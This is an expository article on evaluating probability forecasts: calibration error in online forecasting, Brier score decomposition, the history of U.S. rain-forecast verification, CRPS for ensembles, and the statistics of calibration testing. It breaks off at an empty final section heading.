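# Judging forecasters on repeated outcomes: online calibration and multi-sample indistinguishability

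## What a stream of outcomes lets a judge check

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that may or may not happen. Weather services publish these forecasts every day, and doctors and lenders use programs that compute them for patients and borrowers. Statisticians, game theorists and computer scientists have studied how to judge a forecaster using only a record of forecasts and outcomes. The most familiar criterion is calibration, which compares the forecast probabilities with how often the events happened. A more recent one is outcome indistinguishability, which requires that no observer from a chosen class can tell the real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the forecaster's probabilities. A judge needs many outcomes to apply either criterion, because a single outcome gives little evidence about whether a forecast was good.

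The National Weather Service's *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* defines the chance of rain as the chance that at least 0.01 inch of precipitation falls at a particular point over a stated period, typically twelve hours. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on Tuesday, neither a wet day nor a dry one refutes the forecast, because 30% is well above zero and a dry day was more likely anyway. Neither outcome would have refuted a forecast of 20% or 45% either. A single day can refute only a forecast of exactly 0 or 1.

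A judge can learn more from a hundred forecasts of a 30% chance of rain than from one. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) reports that the standard meteorological reading of such a forecast is that rain follows on 3 out of 10 days with conditions like today's. So about 30 wet days in the hundred would support the forecaster. If the outcomes behave like independent flips of a coin that comes up "rain" 30% of the time, the number of wet days has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. Anything from 21 to 39 wet days would then be unremarkable, while 60 would be more than six standard deviations above the expected 30. Whether a judge may treat rainy days as coin flips depends on how the outcomes repeat.

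### Three kinds of repetition

In the simplest kind of stream, each outcome belongs to a different case, and the cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. For example, a hospital X-rays a new patient, a program estimates the probability that the bone will need a cast, and one patient's result has no effect on the next patient's. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines a many-sample version of its criterion for this setting, where each sample is a new person with an outcome.

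Independent draws let a judge check only averages over groups of cases. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) imagine a large set of scans that all receive a forecast of 50%. Every scan may be truly ambiguous, or half of the patients may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the program unable to tell the two groups apart. With one label per scan, the judge sees an even split either way, and more scans do not help distinguish the two possibilities.

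Several outcomes for the same case would help. Suppose two doctors independently label each scan 1 for a cast or 0 for none. If the scans are ambiguous, the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 appear equally often, but if they are a mixture of clear cases, only 00 and 11 appear. Ahdritz and colleagues call a set of k independent labels of one case a k-snapshot. In this example, k = 2 is enough to distinguish two situations that one label per scan could not, however many scans there were.

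Such data are scarce. A few image and language datasets have repeated human labels, but Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that probabilities based on these labels are estimated from finitely many annotators and can vary with the annotation procedure. Repeated labels also aren't necessarily repeated outcomes. For example, a second doctor's opinion provides another reading of the same scan, but the injury is unchanged. Health outcomes occur only once per patient, as Ahdritz and colleagues concede.

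Daily weather is a single long sequence in which later outcomes may depend on earlier ones. *The weather generation game* (Wilks and Wilby, 1999) traces the evidence for this dependence back to 1852, when Quetelet reported that wet and dry days in Brussels came in longer runs than independent days would produce. A common model makes the probability of rain depend only on whether the previous day was wet. In a town where rain follows a dry day with probability 0.21 and a wet day with probability 0.51, 30% of days are wet in the long run. The formula that Wilks and Wilby give for such a chain puts the standard deviation of the number of wet days in a hundred consecutive days at about 6.2, compared with 4.6 if the days were independent. A forecaster who announces 30% every morning will therefore see 20 or 41 wet days in a hundred more often than independence would imply.

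Dependence between outcomes is less of a problem when the forecaster uses it. Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* points out that a weather forecaster issues forecasts through the year rather than all at once. Each forecast draws on everything that has happened so far, including the outcomes of earlier forecasts. If 30% is the forecaster's probability given all of that, then, on the forecaster's own assumptions, the days with a 30% forecast behave like independent flips of a coin with a 30% chance of heads, however strongly wet days cluster. In the town above, a forecaster who knew the chain would forecast 21% after a dry day and 51% after a wet one, never 30%, and a judge would count the two kinds of day separately.

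In a sequence, unlike in independent draws, outcomes can also depend on the forecasts themselves. For example, drivers respond to a forecast of heavy traffic, and depositors respond to a forecast that their bank will fail.

### The probability of an event that happens once

Rain tomorrow and a patient's five-year survival can each be observed only once, as happening or not, so nobody observes a "true" probability to compare with the forecast. Philosophers and statisticians call this the problem of individual probability. One solution is to sort people into types and read the forecast as a frequency within the type, but Dwork and colleagues object that with data as rich as a genome or a browsing history, every person is the only member of their type. Even where groups exist, it is unclear which one to use. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. Karl's risk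 of failing could be the rate at which he fails his other exams, the rate at which other students fail statistics, or, if he may resit without limit, his own failure rate over the resits. All three are defensible, and they usually differ. Another solution is to suppose that each case has a true probability set by Nature, meaning whatever process produces the outcomes. But Nature may be deterministic, with every probability equal to 0 or 1, and the outcomes alone do not show whether it is. Rothblum therefore calls Nature's true probabilities unknowable in the 2023 survey *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*.

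In a simulation, however, the true probabilities can be known. Dai and colleagues built artificial worlds, including one of companies that may default on their debts, and could calculate the exact probability of every outcome from the rules they had written. For real events, Dawid's *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985) defines probabilities through the record of forecasts and outcomes. Any two sequences of forecasts that meet a sufficiently strict calibration requirement must agree in the long run, and the values they agree on can be taken as the objective probabilities. But these are objective only relative to a body of information, and they change when the forecaster takes more into account. Even with this definition, a judge can compare real forecasts only with outcomes.

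### The forecasting game, round by round

Theorists describe sequential forecasting as a game between two players. Forecaster announces probabilities. Nature chooses outcomes, and may be random, deterministic or hostile. The game lasts T rounds, and Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, give the standard rules for round t:

1. Both players know the history, that is, every earlier forecast and every earlier outcome.
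2. Forecaster chooses a forecast $p_t$ between 0 and 1. At the same time Nature chooses the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Neither player sees the other's current choice.
3. Both choices become public and join the history.

If Nature chooses at random, Forecaster does not learn the odds, only the result.

Forecaster may also randomise the forecast itself, for example by tossing a coin and announcing a 40% chance of rain on heads and 50% on tails. Nature may know the method and its odds, but has to fix the outcome without knowing how the coin fell. Forecaster randomises to protect against an opponent who could otherwise work out the next forecast and choose whichever outcome it made less likely, not to express uncertainty about the rain. No method can guarantee calibration without randomising, or against a Nature that also sees the random draw, as Gupta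 and Ramdas (2022) recall in *Faster online calibration without randomization*.

The rules separately specify how much Nature may react to Forecaster. An adaptive adversary may use the full history, including past forecasts, to pick each outcome, while an oblivious adversary may not use the forecasts. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, note that an oblivious adversary therefore amounts to a probability distribution over whole sequences of outcomes. It could equally draw the entire sequence before the first round and keep it hidden from Forecaster.

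Oblivious outcomes don't depend on the forecasts, but they can depend on each other. The weather in the town above is oblivious because its rain depends on the previous day's rain and not on any forecast. Traffic that reacts to traffic forecasts is adaptive. A guarantee that holds against an adaptive adversary holds for both, and for any other sequence of outcomes, however it arises.

### Calibration and its error

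Forecaster is calibrated if, among the rounds on which the forecast was p, the event happened in a fraction p of them, for every value p that Forecaster used. Real records meet this only roughly, so a judge needs a measure of the shortfall. Write $n_T(p)$ for the number of rounds, out of T, with forecast p, and $m_T(p)$ for the number of those rounds on which the event happened. The cumulative calibration error is

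$$\mathrm{calerr}(T) = \sum_{p} \left| m_T(p) - p \cdot n_T(p) \right|.$$

The product $p \cdot n_T(p)$ is the number of events to expect if the forecasts are right. Here is a record of 350 days:

| Forecast p | Days with that forecast | Expected wet days | Observed wet days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 38 | 2 |

The calibration error is 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 days, or about 0.03 per day. Many papers call this measure ECE, for "expected calibration error", but machine learning researchers mostly use that name for the sum divided by the number of cases. "Calibration error" on its own means the cumulative sum.

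In this formula, surpluses and deficits cancel within one forecast value, so a wet spell can make up for an earlier dry one, but the absolute value stops them from cancelling between values. The formula also treats 0.30 and 0.31 as unrelated. Someone who forecasts a fair coin as 0.5001, then 0.5002, and so on, never repeating a number, adds a gap of about one half on every toss, although the forecasts are nearly perfect. The theory therefore usually restricts forecasters to a finite set of values, and Dawid's 1982 paper pools all days with a forecast close to a given number.

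### Why the error should grow more slowly than T

Each round adds at most 1 to the calibration error, so the total never exceeds T. If Forecaster says 30% on a tenth of all days and it keeps raining on 40% of those days, that fault alone contributes 0.01 × T. The basic aim in the sequential setting is for the total to grow more slowly than T, written o(T), so that the error per round shrinks towards zero. This rules out such a lasting fault at any value that Forecaster uses on a fixed share of the rounds. It still allows large errors at rarely used values, since a value used on only a thousand days in a million can be completely wrong and add at most a thousand to the total.

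A judge can't require the error to stay near zero, because chance alone makes it grow. Someone who announces 50% for every toss of a fair coin gives the right probability each time, yet after 10,000 tosses the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 40. This typical difference grows like the square root of the number of tosses, T.

An error of O(f(T)) is at most some constant times f(T) once T is large, an error of Ω(f(T)) is at least some constant times f(T), and Θ(f(T)) means both. The fair-coin error is Θ(√T) on average. For forecasting against an adversary, Foster and Vohra's classical upper bound of O($T^{2/3}$) means that some forecaster keeps the expected error, averaged over both players' random choices, that low against every Nature. The lower bound of Ω($T^{0.54389}$), which Dagan and colleagues proved, means that some Nature, in their case an oblivious one, forces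 at least that much expected error on every forecaster. If the constant is 1, an error of $T^{2/3}$ is 100 over a thousand rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 10,000 over a million rounds, or 0.01 per round. The notation leaves out the constant, so a better exponent may give a smaller error only in very long records.

A forecaster can have zero calibration error and still know very little. In an example from Dagan and colleagues, it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second. One forecaster predicts a 100% chance of rain each day in the first half and 0% in the second, while another predicts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome, gives the first forecaster a perfect 0 and the second 0.25.

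## Scoring a forecaster's record, as weather services do

Meteorologists were arguing about how to score forecasts long before they routinely issued probabilities. In 1884 J. P. Finley published results from experimental tornado forecasts in the central and eastern United States, and reported that over 95% had been correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, calls this a signal event in the history of verification, the meteorologists' word for comparing forecasts with what happened. Finley's percentage included correct forecasts of "no tornado". Tornadoes are so rare that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would also have scored very highly.

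Such a trick gains less with rain, which is more common, but rain forecasts suffered from vague wording. In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, Stallard, writing from the Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office, complained that some forecasters wrote "chance" when they meant 50% and others when they meant less than 20%. A judge can't count how often "chance" came true without knowing what it meant. Percentages remove the ambiguity, and a few meteorologists had been writing about percentage forecasts of rain since at least 1920.

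### Brier's score and the problem of hedging

Glenn Brier, also at the Weather Bureau, worried about how scoring affects forecasters. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their score than to analyse the weather. They may then "hedge" by announcing something other than what they think will happen. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to hedge, and thought probability forecasts made one possible.

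Brier's answer was the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. In the notation of the forecasting game, with N for the number of days,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} (p_t - y_t)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores were double the modern ones and ranged from 0 to 2. All scores below use the modern scale, from 0 to 1.

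To see why hedging doesn't pay, suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is q but announces p. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the announcement, and the second is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% expects a score of 0.21 from announcing 30%, 0.25 from announcing 50% and 0.30 from announcing 0%. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if its expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they believe. Many natural-looking scores lack this property. If the judge averaged the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from announcing 30% and 0.30 from announcing 0%, and so would have a reason to misreport.

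Brier thought that a little experience with the score would stop forecasters from giving only probabilities of zero and one. This assumes that they want the lowest expected score. Someone who wants to finish first among fifty colleagues may still gain by exaggerating, because exaggerated forecasts score better than honest ones when they happen to be right.

This argument doesn't require the days to be independent. Foster and Hart (2023) note in *Calibeating* that if the weather follows some probability distribution over whole sequences, the forecasts with the best expected Brier score are the true probabilities for each day given everything that came before. So a judge can score a long sequence of dependent days in the same way as a set of unrelated cases.

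Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts, and it rained three of the ten times. The forecasters scored about 0.095. Saying 30% every day would have scored 0.21, and using a long-run average of, say, 20% would have scored 0.22. The comparison with the long-run average matters in practice because nobody knows in advance that the ten days will be wetter than usual. A forecaster who senses that they will be scores slightly better, even without being able to say which days will be wet.

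### Working through a hundred days

A Brier score such as 0.2060 is hard to interpret on its own. The usual procedure is to examine the record group by group, then split the score into parts. For example, a forecaster might announce a 20% chance of rain on 60 days and a 70% chance on 40 days.

The first step is to group the days by forecast and count the wet ones.

| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
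|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 15 | 25% | 15 × 0.64 + 45 × 0.04 = 11.4 |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 26 × 0.09 + 14 × 0.49 = 9.2 |

The second step is to draw a reliability diagram, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. This record gives two points, at (0.20, 0.25) and (0.70, 0.65). Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The first point is slightly above it because it rained more often than forecast, and the second is slightly below because it rained less often. Most diagrams also have a horizontal line at the base rate, the share of all days that were wet, which is 41% here. A group of days improves on a constant forecast of the base rate if its point is vertically closer to the diagonal than to this line. Both groups do, since their points are each 0.05 from the diagonal but 0.16 and 0.24 from the base-rate line. Bars or shading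 usually show how often each forecast was made, since points based on fewer days deserve less attention.

Third comes the Brier score itself. The squared errors add up to 20.6, and dividing by 100 days gives 0.2060.

The last step is the split, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in its three-part form in 1973. Write n(p) for the number of days with forecast p, o(p) for the observed frequency on those days, and b for the base rate. Then the Brier score equals reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

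$$\text{reliability} = \sum_p \frac{n(p)}{N}\,(p - o(p))^2, \quad \text{resolution} = \sum_p \frac{n(p)}{N}\,(o(p) - b)^2, \quad \text{uncertainty} = b(1-b).$$

For the hundred days:

- Reliability is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0025. Despite the name, a low value is good. It measures how far the forecasts were from the frequencies that followed them.
- Resolution is 0.6 × 0.16² + 0.4 × 0.24² = 0.0384. It measures how well the forecaster separated wetter days from drier ones, and a high value is good.
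- Uncertainty is 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.2419, the score of someone who announced 41% every day. It depends only on the weather.

And 0.0025 − 0.0384 + 0.2419 is 0.2060, as it should be.

Within one group, the average squared error is o(1 − o) + (p − o)², by the same identity that showed why honest forecasts score best on average. Averaging the second term over the groups gives the reliability. Averaging the first gives the variation that remains inside the groups, which Foster and Hart call the refinement score. Here it is 0.2035, which equals the uncertainty, 0.2419, minus the resolution. The split is exact only if all forecasts in a group are the same number. Pooling all forecasts between 20% and 30%, for example, leaves a small remainder.

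So a Brier score of 0.2060 is a modest achievement. Weather services often express such a result as a skill score, the fraction by which the forecaster improved on the base rate, which here is 1 − 0.2060/0.2419, or about 15%. Nearly all the room for improvement is in resolution. If the forecaster had said 25% and 65% instead of 20% and 70%, the reliability term would have been zero, but the Brier score would have fallen only to 0.2035.

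The cumulative calibration error of the same record is |15 − 12| + |26 − 28| = 5 days, or 0.05 per day. It uses the same gaps as the reliability term, but adds their sizes instead of averaging their squares. Foster and Hart show that the calibration error per day goes to zero if and only if the reliability term does. A proof that the calibration error grows more slowly than T therefore also proves that the reliability term goes to zero, but it implies nothing about resolution.

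### Calibrated and uninformative

In the earlier example, it rained only in the first half of a period. In Foster and Hart's variant, it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. Over an even number of days, forecasts of 100% on odd days and 0% on even days are calibrated, and so is a constant forecast of 50%. The Brier scores are again 0 and 0.25, and because both sets of forecasts are calibrated, the whole difference is in resolution.

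Foster and Hart mention a further forecaster for the same weather, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. This one is badly calibrated. It always rains after "75%" and never after "25%", so the calibration error is 25 in a hundred days. The Brier score is 0.0625, though, far better than the 0.25 of the perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. Anyone who kept a record would soon learn to read "75%" as "certain rain". Foster and Hart describe this by separating the sorting of days into bins from the label on each bin. The 75/25 forecaster sorts perfectly and labels badly, and somebody else can correct the labels afterwards. Nobody can recover the difference between odd and even days from a record that says 50% throughout. (Correcting labels as the days go by, without hindsight, takes more care, and Foster and Hart call their way of doing it calibeating.)

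They conclude that a judge should test experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone. That seems right, but the Brier score can't reach zero in every climate. If each day's weather is an independent toss of a fair coin, no forecaster can expect a score below 0.25, however much they know. Forecasters can do better when the weather has patterns. Suppose rain nearly always lasts exactly two days, so that after a first wet day a second follows with probability 90%. A forecaster who notices this can put the days that follow a first wet day in a separate bin, where the variance is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The judge can't tell from the score alone whether a disappointing number comes from a poor forecaster or from weather without patterns, so the score is mainly useful for comparing forecasters over the same days.

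Meteorologists and statisticians also use the term sharpness for how far forecasts are from middling, noncommittal ones. Forecasts of only 0% and 100% are the sharpest possible. Unlike resolution, sharpness doesn't depend on the outcomes, so any forecaster can increase it by exaggerating. In an influential 2007 paper, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery therefore made the aim sharpness *subject to calibration*, which means preferring the sharpest forecasts among those that match the observed frequencies. When forecasts are calibrated, their variance equals their resolution, so sharpness measures how much the forecaster knows, but if they aren't calibrated, it may measure only confidence.

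### What the records of American rain forecasts showed

Brier's paper includes a table of 85 rain forecasts from a longer experimental series. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts that gave it a chance below 20%, but only half of those that gave it a chance of 80% or more. Rain was more frequent after higher forecasts, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. Some colleagues disliked the new score at first, which Brier attributed partly to their disillusionment at finding how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence.

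According to *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975), the Travelers Weather Service began regularly issuing rain probabilities to the public in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955, and government forecasters followed in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957. The National Weather Service began issuing them nationwide in 1965. In their 1984 survey, *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, Murphy and Winkler called their field unique for having very large sets of probability forecasts that had been evaluated in detail.

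In their own experiment in St. Louis, from November 1972 to March 1973, fourteen forecasters on regular duty wrote down several probabilities each shift for three successive twelve-hour periods. This produced 771 sets of forecasts over 257 occasions. Each set included an average probability of rain for a point in the metropolitan area, the probability of rain at each of five gauges, and the probability of rain at one or more of twenty gauges across the area. The forecasts for the average point and for the individual gauges were quite reliable. The forecasters rarely distinguished between the five gauges, and rainfall differed little among them.

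The forecasts of rain *somewhere* in the area were much too low. Rain somewhere in the area is at least as likely as rain at any single gauge, and usually more likely, but the forecasters seem not to have raised their probabilities enough to reflect this. Winkler and Murphy also cite a survey of almost 700 National Weather Service forecasters, in which only 40.1% preferred the official definition of a rain probability and 35.6% preferred the probability of rain somewhere in the area. If a forecaster means rain anywhere in the city and a judge scores the forecast against a single gauge, the judge will find a calibration error caused by a misunderstanding about the event.

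Later evaluations were favourable on the whole. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. In *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (1992), they again found the service's rain forecasts relatively well calibrated, but somewhat lacking in resolution, which suggests that calibration was easier to achieve.

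Commercial forecasts did worse on that half. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared fourteen months of daily forecasts from the company's website with hourly observations at 42 places, one per state. The 169,163 forecasts ranged from the same day to nine days ahead. Same-day forecasts of 40% to 90% matched the observed frequencies well, but low ones didn't. The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained 5.5% of the time. That is about 270 wet days, when one would expect 986. This one forecast value adds more than 700 to the cumulative calibration error, far more than bad luck could explain.

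Bickel and Kim suggest that this came from how the company edited its forecasts. Its meteorologists didn't change the probabilities directly. They changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the numbers to fit. Any probability up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, so the program apparently treated all of these as nearly equivalent. If this explanation is right, the company need not have been trying to avoid complaints, which people make more often about unexpected rain than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need.

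The longer-range forecasts, which people rarely edited, had a different fault. Eight days ahead, The Weather Channel forecast a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and 50% only 95 times. The eight-day forecasts were nearly as sharp as the same-day ones (a variance of 0.049 against 0.053). But the skill score was 36% for the same day and −12% at eight days, so a reader would have done better to use the base rate than the eight-day forecast. At nine days, the frequency of rain ranged only from 12% to 32% whatever the forecast was, so calibrated forecasts would have stayed within that range. As Bickel and Kim point out, calibration need not get worse at longer range. A forecaster who knows less should give forecasts closer to the base rate.

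A much larger comparison, Bickel, Floehr and Kim's *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), covered 12.8 million forecasts gathered over two years at 734 stations. The Weather Channel's forecasts for three to seven days ahead were now too dry on average, and so were the National Weather Service's. In the warm half of the year, the Service's three-day forecasts averaged 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. The Service's website left forecasts of 0% blank, and usually those of 10% too. The researchers counted every blank as 0%, which may explain part of the Service's dry bias.

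Even so, the National Weather Service had the better skill scores, with 46.9% for next-day forecasts in the cool season, compared with 42.0% for The Weather Channel. Its forecasts covered a slightly earlier period in western time zones, which made them a little easier, but it also led in the Northeast, where the periods were identical. Resolution added roughly ten times as much to its skill scores as miscalibration subtracted, so a moderate bias lowered them only slightly.

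Comparing raw Brier scores across different tasks can be misleading, as the results for CustomWeather, the third provider in the study, show. Its next-day score in the cool season was 0.119, worse than The Weather Channel's 0.098, but it forecast rain over 24 hours instead of 12. It rained in about 31% of the longer periods and 22% of the shorter ones, so the uncertainty term was larger for CustomWeather, 0.213 against 0.169. The skill score adjusts for this difference, and CustomWeather's was slightly higher, at 43.8%.

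### From rain to temperature

Temperature isn't a yes-or-no event, but forecasts of it can be scored the same way if the forecaster gives a range and the probability that the temperature will fall inside it. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) describes an experiment that did this with daily highs and lows. If a forecaster attaches 75% to each range, about 75% of the temperatures should fall inside. Modern weather centres produce more detailed forecasts than a range by running a model many times, varying the starting conditions or the model itself slightly. They call the set of runs an ensemble and each run a member. If 15 out of 50 members have rain in Vienna on Thursday, the simplest forecast is a 30% chance of rain. The same 50 members also provide 50 temperatures, which together represent a probability distribution.

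The standard score for such a distribution is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Choose a threshold, say 15 °C, and treat "at most 15 °C" as a yes-or-no event. The forecast distribution assigns it a probability, and the squared difference between that probability and the outcome is an ordinary Brier score for one day. The CRPS adds up these squared differences over all possible thresholds:

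$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx,$$

where F(x) is the forecast probability of a temperature of at most x, y is the temperature that occurred, and the bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The result is in degrees, and lower is better. Like the Brier score, it is proper.

Suppose that three members predict 14, 16 and 18 °C, and the temperature is 17 °C. Between 14 and 16 the forecast probability is 1/3 and the outcome is 0, which contributes 2 × 1/9. From 16 to 17 the probability is 2/3 and the outcome is still 0, which contributes 4/9. From 17 to 18 the probability is still 2/3 but the outcome is 1, which contributes 1/9. The total is 7/9, or about 0.78 °C. If all three members had predicted 16 °C, the CRPS would have been 1 °C, the size of the error. The spread-out ensemble scores better because it gave some weight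 to warmer temperatures, but it would have scored worse if the temperature had been exactly 16 °C.

A judge can check the calibration of an ensemble with a rank histogram. Each day, the judge sorts the members from coldest to warmest and notes where the observed temperature falls among them. Three members create four slots: below all of them, in either of the two gaps, or above all of them. If the observed temperature behaves like one more member, each slot should come up equally often over many days, and the histogram should be flat. A U shape means the temperature falls outside the ensemble too often, so the members are too close together. A hump means they are too far apart, and a slope means they are systematically too warm or too cold.

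A related check uses the spread of an ensemble of forecasts. Over many days, the typical distance of the members from their average should match the typical error of that average, apart from a small correction for the number of members. A ratio of spread to error below 1 indicates overconfidence.

An uninformative forecast can pass both checks, just as it could be calibrated in the alternating weather. As long as the climate is steady, an ensemble of 50 temperatures drawn at random from past years for the same date will have a nearly flat histogram and about the right spread, but it contains no information about this particular Thursday. Errors can also cancel if the members are too warm in summer and too cold in winter. Weather centres therefore publish the CRPS alongside these checks.

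Developers of machine-learning forecasts now use the same measures. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2025), Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their GenCast model on the weather of 2019, a year kept out of its training data. They compared it with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, widely regarded as the best in operation. GenCast had the better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and its spread and rank histograms were about as good as the European ensemble's. The study checked both forecasts against gridded reconstructions of the weather rather than station readings, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the American rain studies.

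The European Centre put its own machine-learning ensemble into operation in July 2025. Lang and colleagues described the underlying model in *AIFS-CRPS* (2024). They trained it to minimise a version of the CRPS directly, and found that it beat the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables up to about two weeks ahead. Google DeepMind took the same approach with its next model, FGN, which improved on GenCast in almost every respect. Alet and colleagues presented FGN in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025).

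Training a model on the score used to judge it is mostly harmless if the score is proper, because giving the right probabilities minimizes the expected CRPS, so the model has little incentive for the hedging that worried Brier. But these scores are calculated for one place and one variable at a time. If someone shuffled the ensemble members separately at each location, so that a wet forecast for Vienna was paired with a dry one for Bratislava, an hour away, every local CRPS and rank histogram would stay the same. The individual members would no longer contain realistic storms, and the ensemble would give the wrong probability of floods in both cities at once despite its excellent score.

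## Telling a bad forecaster from bad luck

In the forecaster's hundred-day record, the number of wet days differed from the expected number by 3 on the 60 days with a 20% forecast, and by 2 on the 40 days with a 70% forecast. Perfect probabilities would have produced gaps too. If the chance of rain had been exactly 20% on each of the 60 days, the number of wet days would have a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 3.1. For the other 40 days, it is √(40 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 2.9. Both gaps are smaller than one standard deviation.

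The calibration error adds up the sizes of the gaps, so the useful comparison is with the average size of a gap, ignoring its sign. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, this is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. A perfectly calibrated forecaster should therefore expect an error of about

$$0.8 \times 3.1 + 0.8 \times 2.9 \approx 4.8 \text{ days}.$$

The observed error of 5 is no evidence of a fault. A chi-squared test, which divides each gap by its standard deviation and adds the squares, supports the same conclusion, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse on it about half the time. The reliability term of the Brier score was 0.0025, below the average of 0.0037 that chance alone would produce.

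But the record doesn't rule out a bad forecaster either. If the real chance of rain on the "20%" days was 25%, then 15 is exactly the expected number of wet days. It takes about 250 forecasts of 20% for a gap of five percentage points to equal two standard deviations. By comparison, The Weather Channel's shortfall of wet days after same-day forecasts of 20% was about 25 standard deviations, if the days were independent.

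### How the bins change the answer

Chance makes the measured calibration error too high on average, and more so when the judge divides the record more finely. Suppose rain has a 30% chance on each of a hundred days. A forecaster who always says 30% should expect a calibration error of about 3.7. One who spreads the forecasts evenly over ten values between 29.5% and 30.5% should expect about 11, and one who never repeats a number should expect about 42. The three forecasters are almost equally good, so a judge who ranked them by calibration error would mostly be rewarding the use of fewer distinct values.

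Pooling similar forecasts into bins reduces this bias but can hide real faults. If it rains too often after forecasts of 25% and too rarely after forecasts of 35%, the two errors may cancel when those forecasts share a bin. The choice of bins also affects the result. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows reliability diagrams for 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the summer of 2016. The diagrams with nine, ten and eleven equal bins differed drastically. The ten-bin diagram had a sharp spike at a forecast of about 25%, where a bin contained few days.

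They propose setting the bins from the data by isotonic regression, which assumes only that rain doesn't become less likely as the forecast rises. The procedure sorts the days from the lowest forecast to the highest and starts with each day in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher frequency of rain than the next group up, the two merge, until the frequency never falls from one group to the next. For example, if forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% are followed by dry, wet, dry, dry and wet days, the middle three merge into one group with a frequency of one third. In Niamey, the method put all the European Centre's forecasts between 17% and 38% in one group, where it rained 12.5% of the time, and those between 40% and 81% in another, where it rained 48.1% of the time.

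Isotonic regression removes the arbitrary choice, but it still fits some of the noise, so the judge also needs to know how far a calibrated forecaster's diagram would stray from the diagonal by chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues credit Bröcker and Smith with a way to estimate this by simulation. A computer draws a new outcome for every day using the forecast probability, redraws the diagram, and repeats this many times. The range that contains the middle 90% of the simulated points at each forecast value is called a consistency bar. For the hundred-day record, the bars run from roughly 12% to 28% for the lower forecast and from 58% to 82% for the higher one. The observed frequencies of 25% and 65% are inside their bars. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, a diagram with ten independent points will have one outside its 90% bar on average.

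### Checking a record while it grows

Consistency bars suit a record whose length the judge fixed in advance, but weather services monitor their forecasts continuously. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) describe a forecaster who updates a model, plans to test it after a year, and notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test at that point isn't valid, because the data prompted the decision to test. But if the forecaster waits and the bias changes direction, a test on the full year may miss it.

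The more often a judge tests a forecaster's record, the more likely a false alarm becomes. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate on one fixed date has a rate of about 19% if the judge applies it on ten evenly spaced dates and stops at the first rejection. With a hundred dates the rate is about 37%, and with no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is eventually certain. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) simulated 10,000 rounds and tracked how often ordinary 95% confidence intervals had missed the true value at least once. That rate rose well above 5% and kept increasing.

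### Betting against the forecaster

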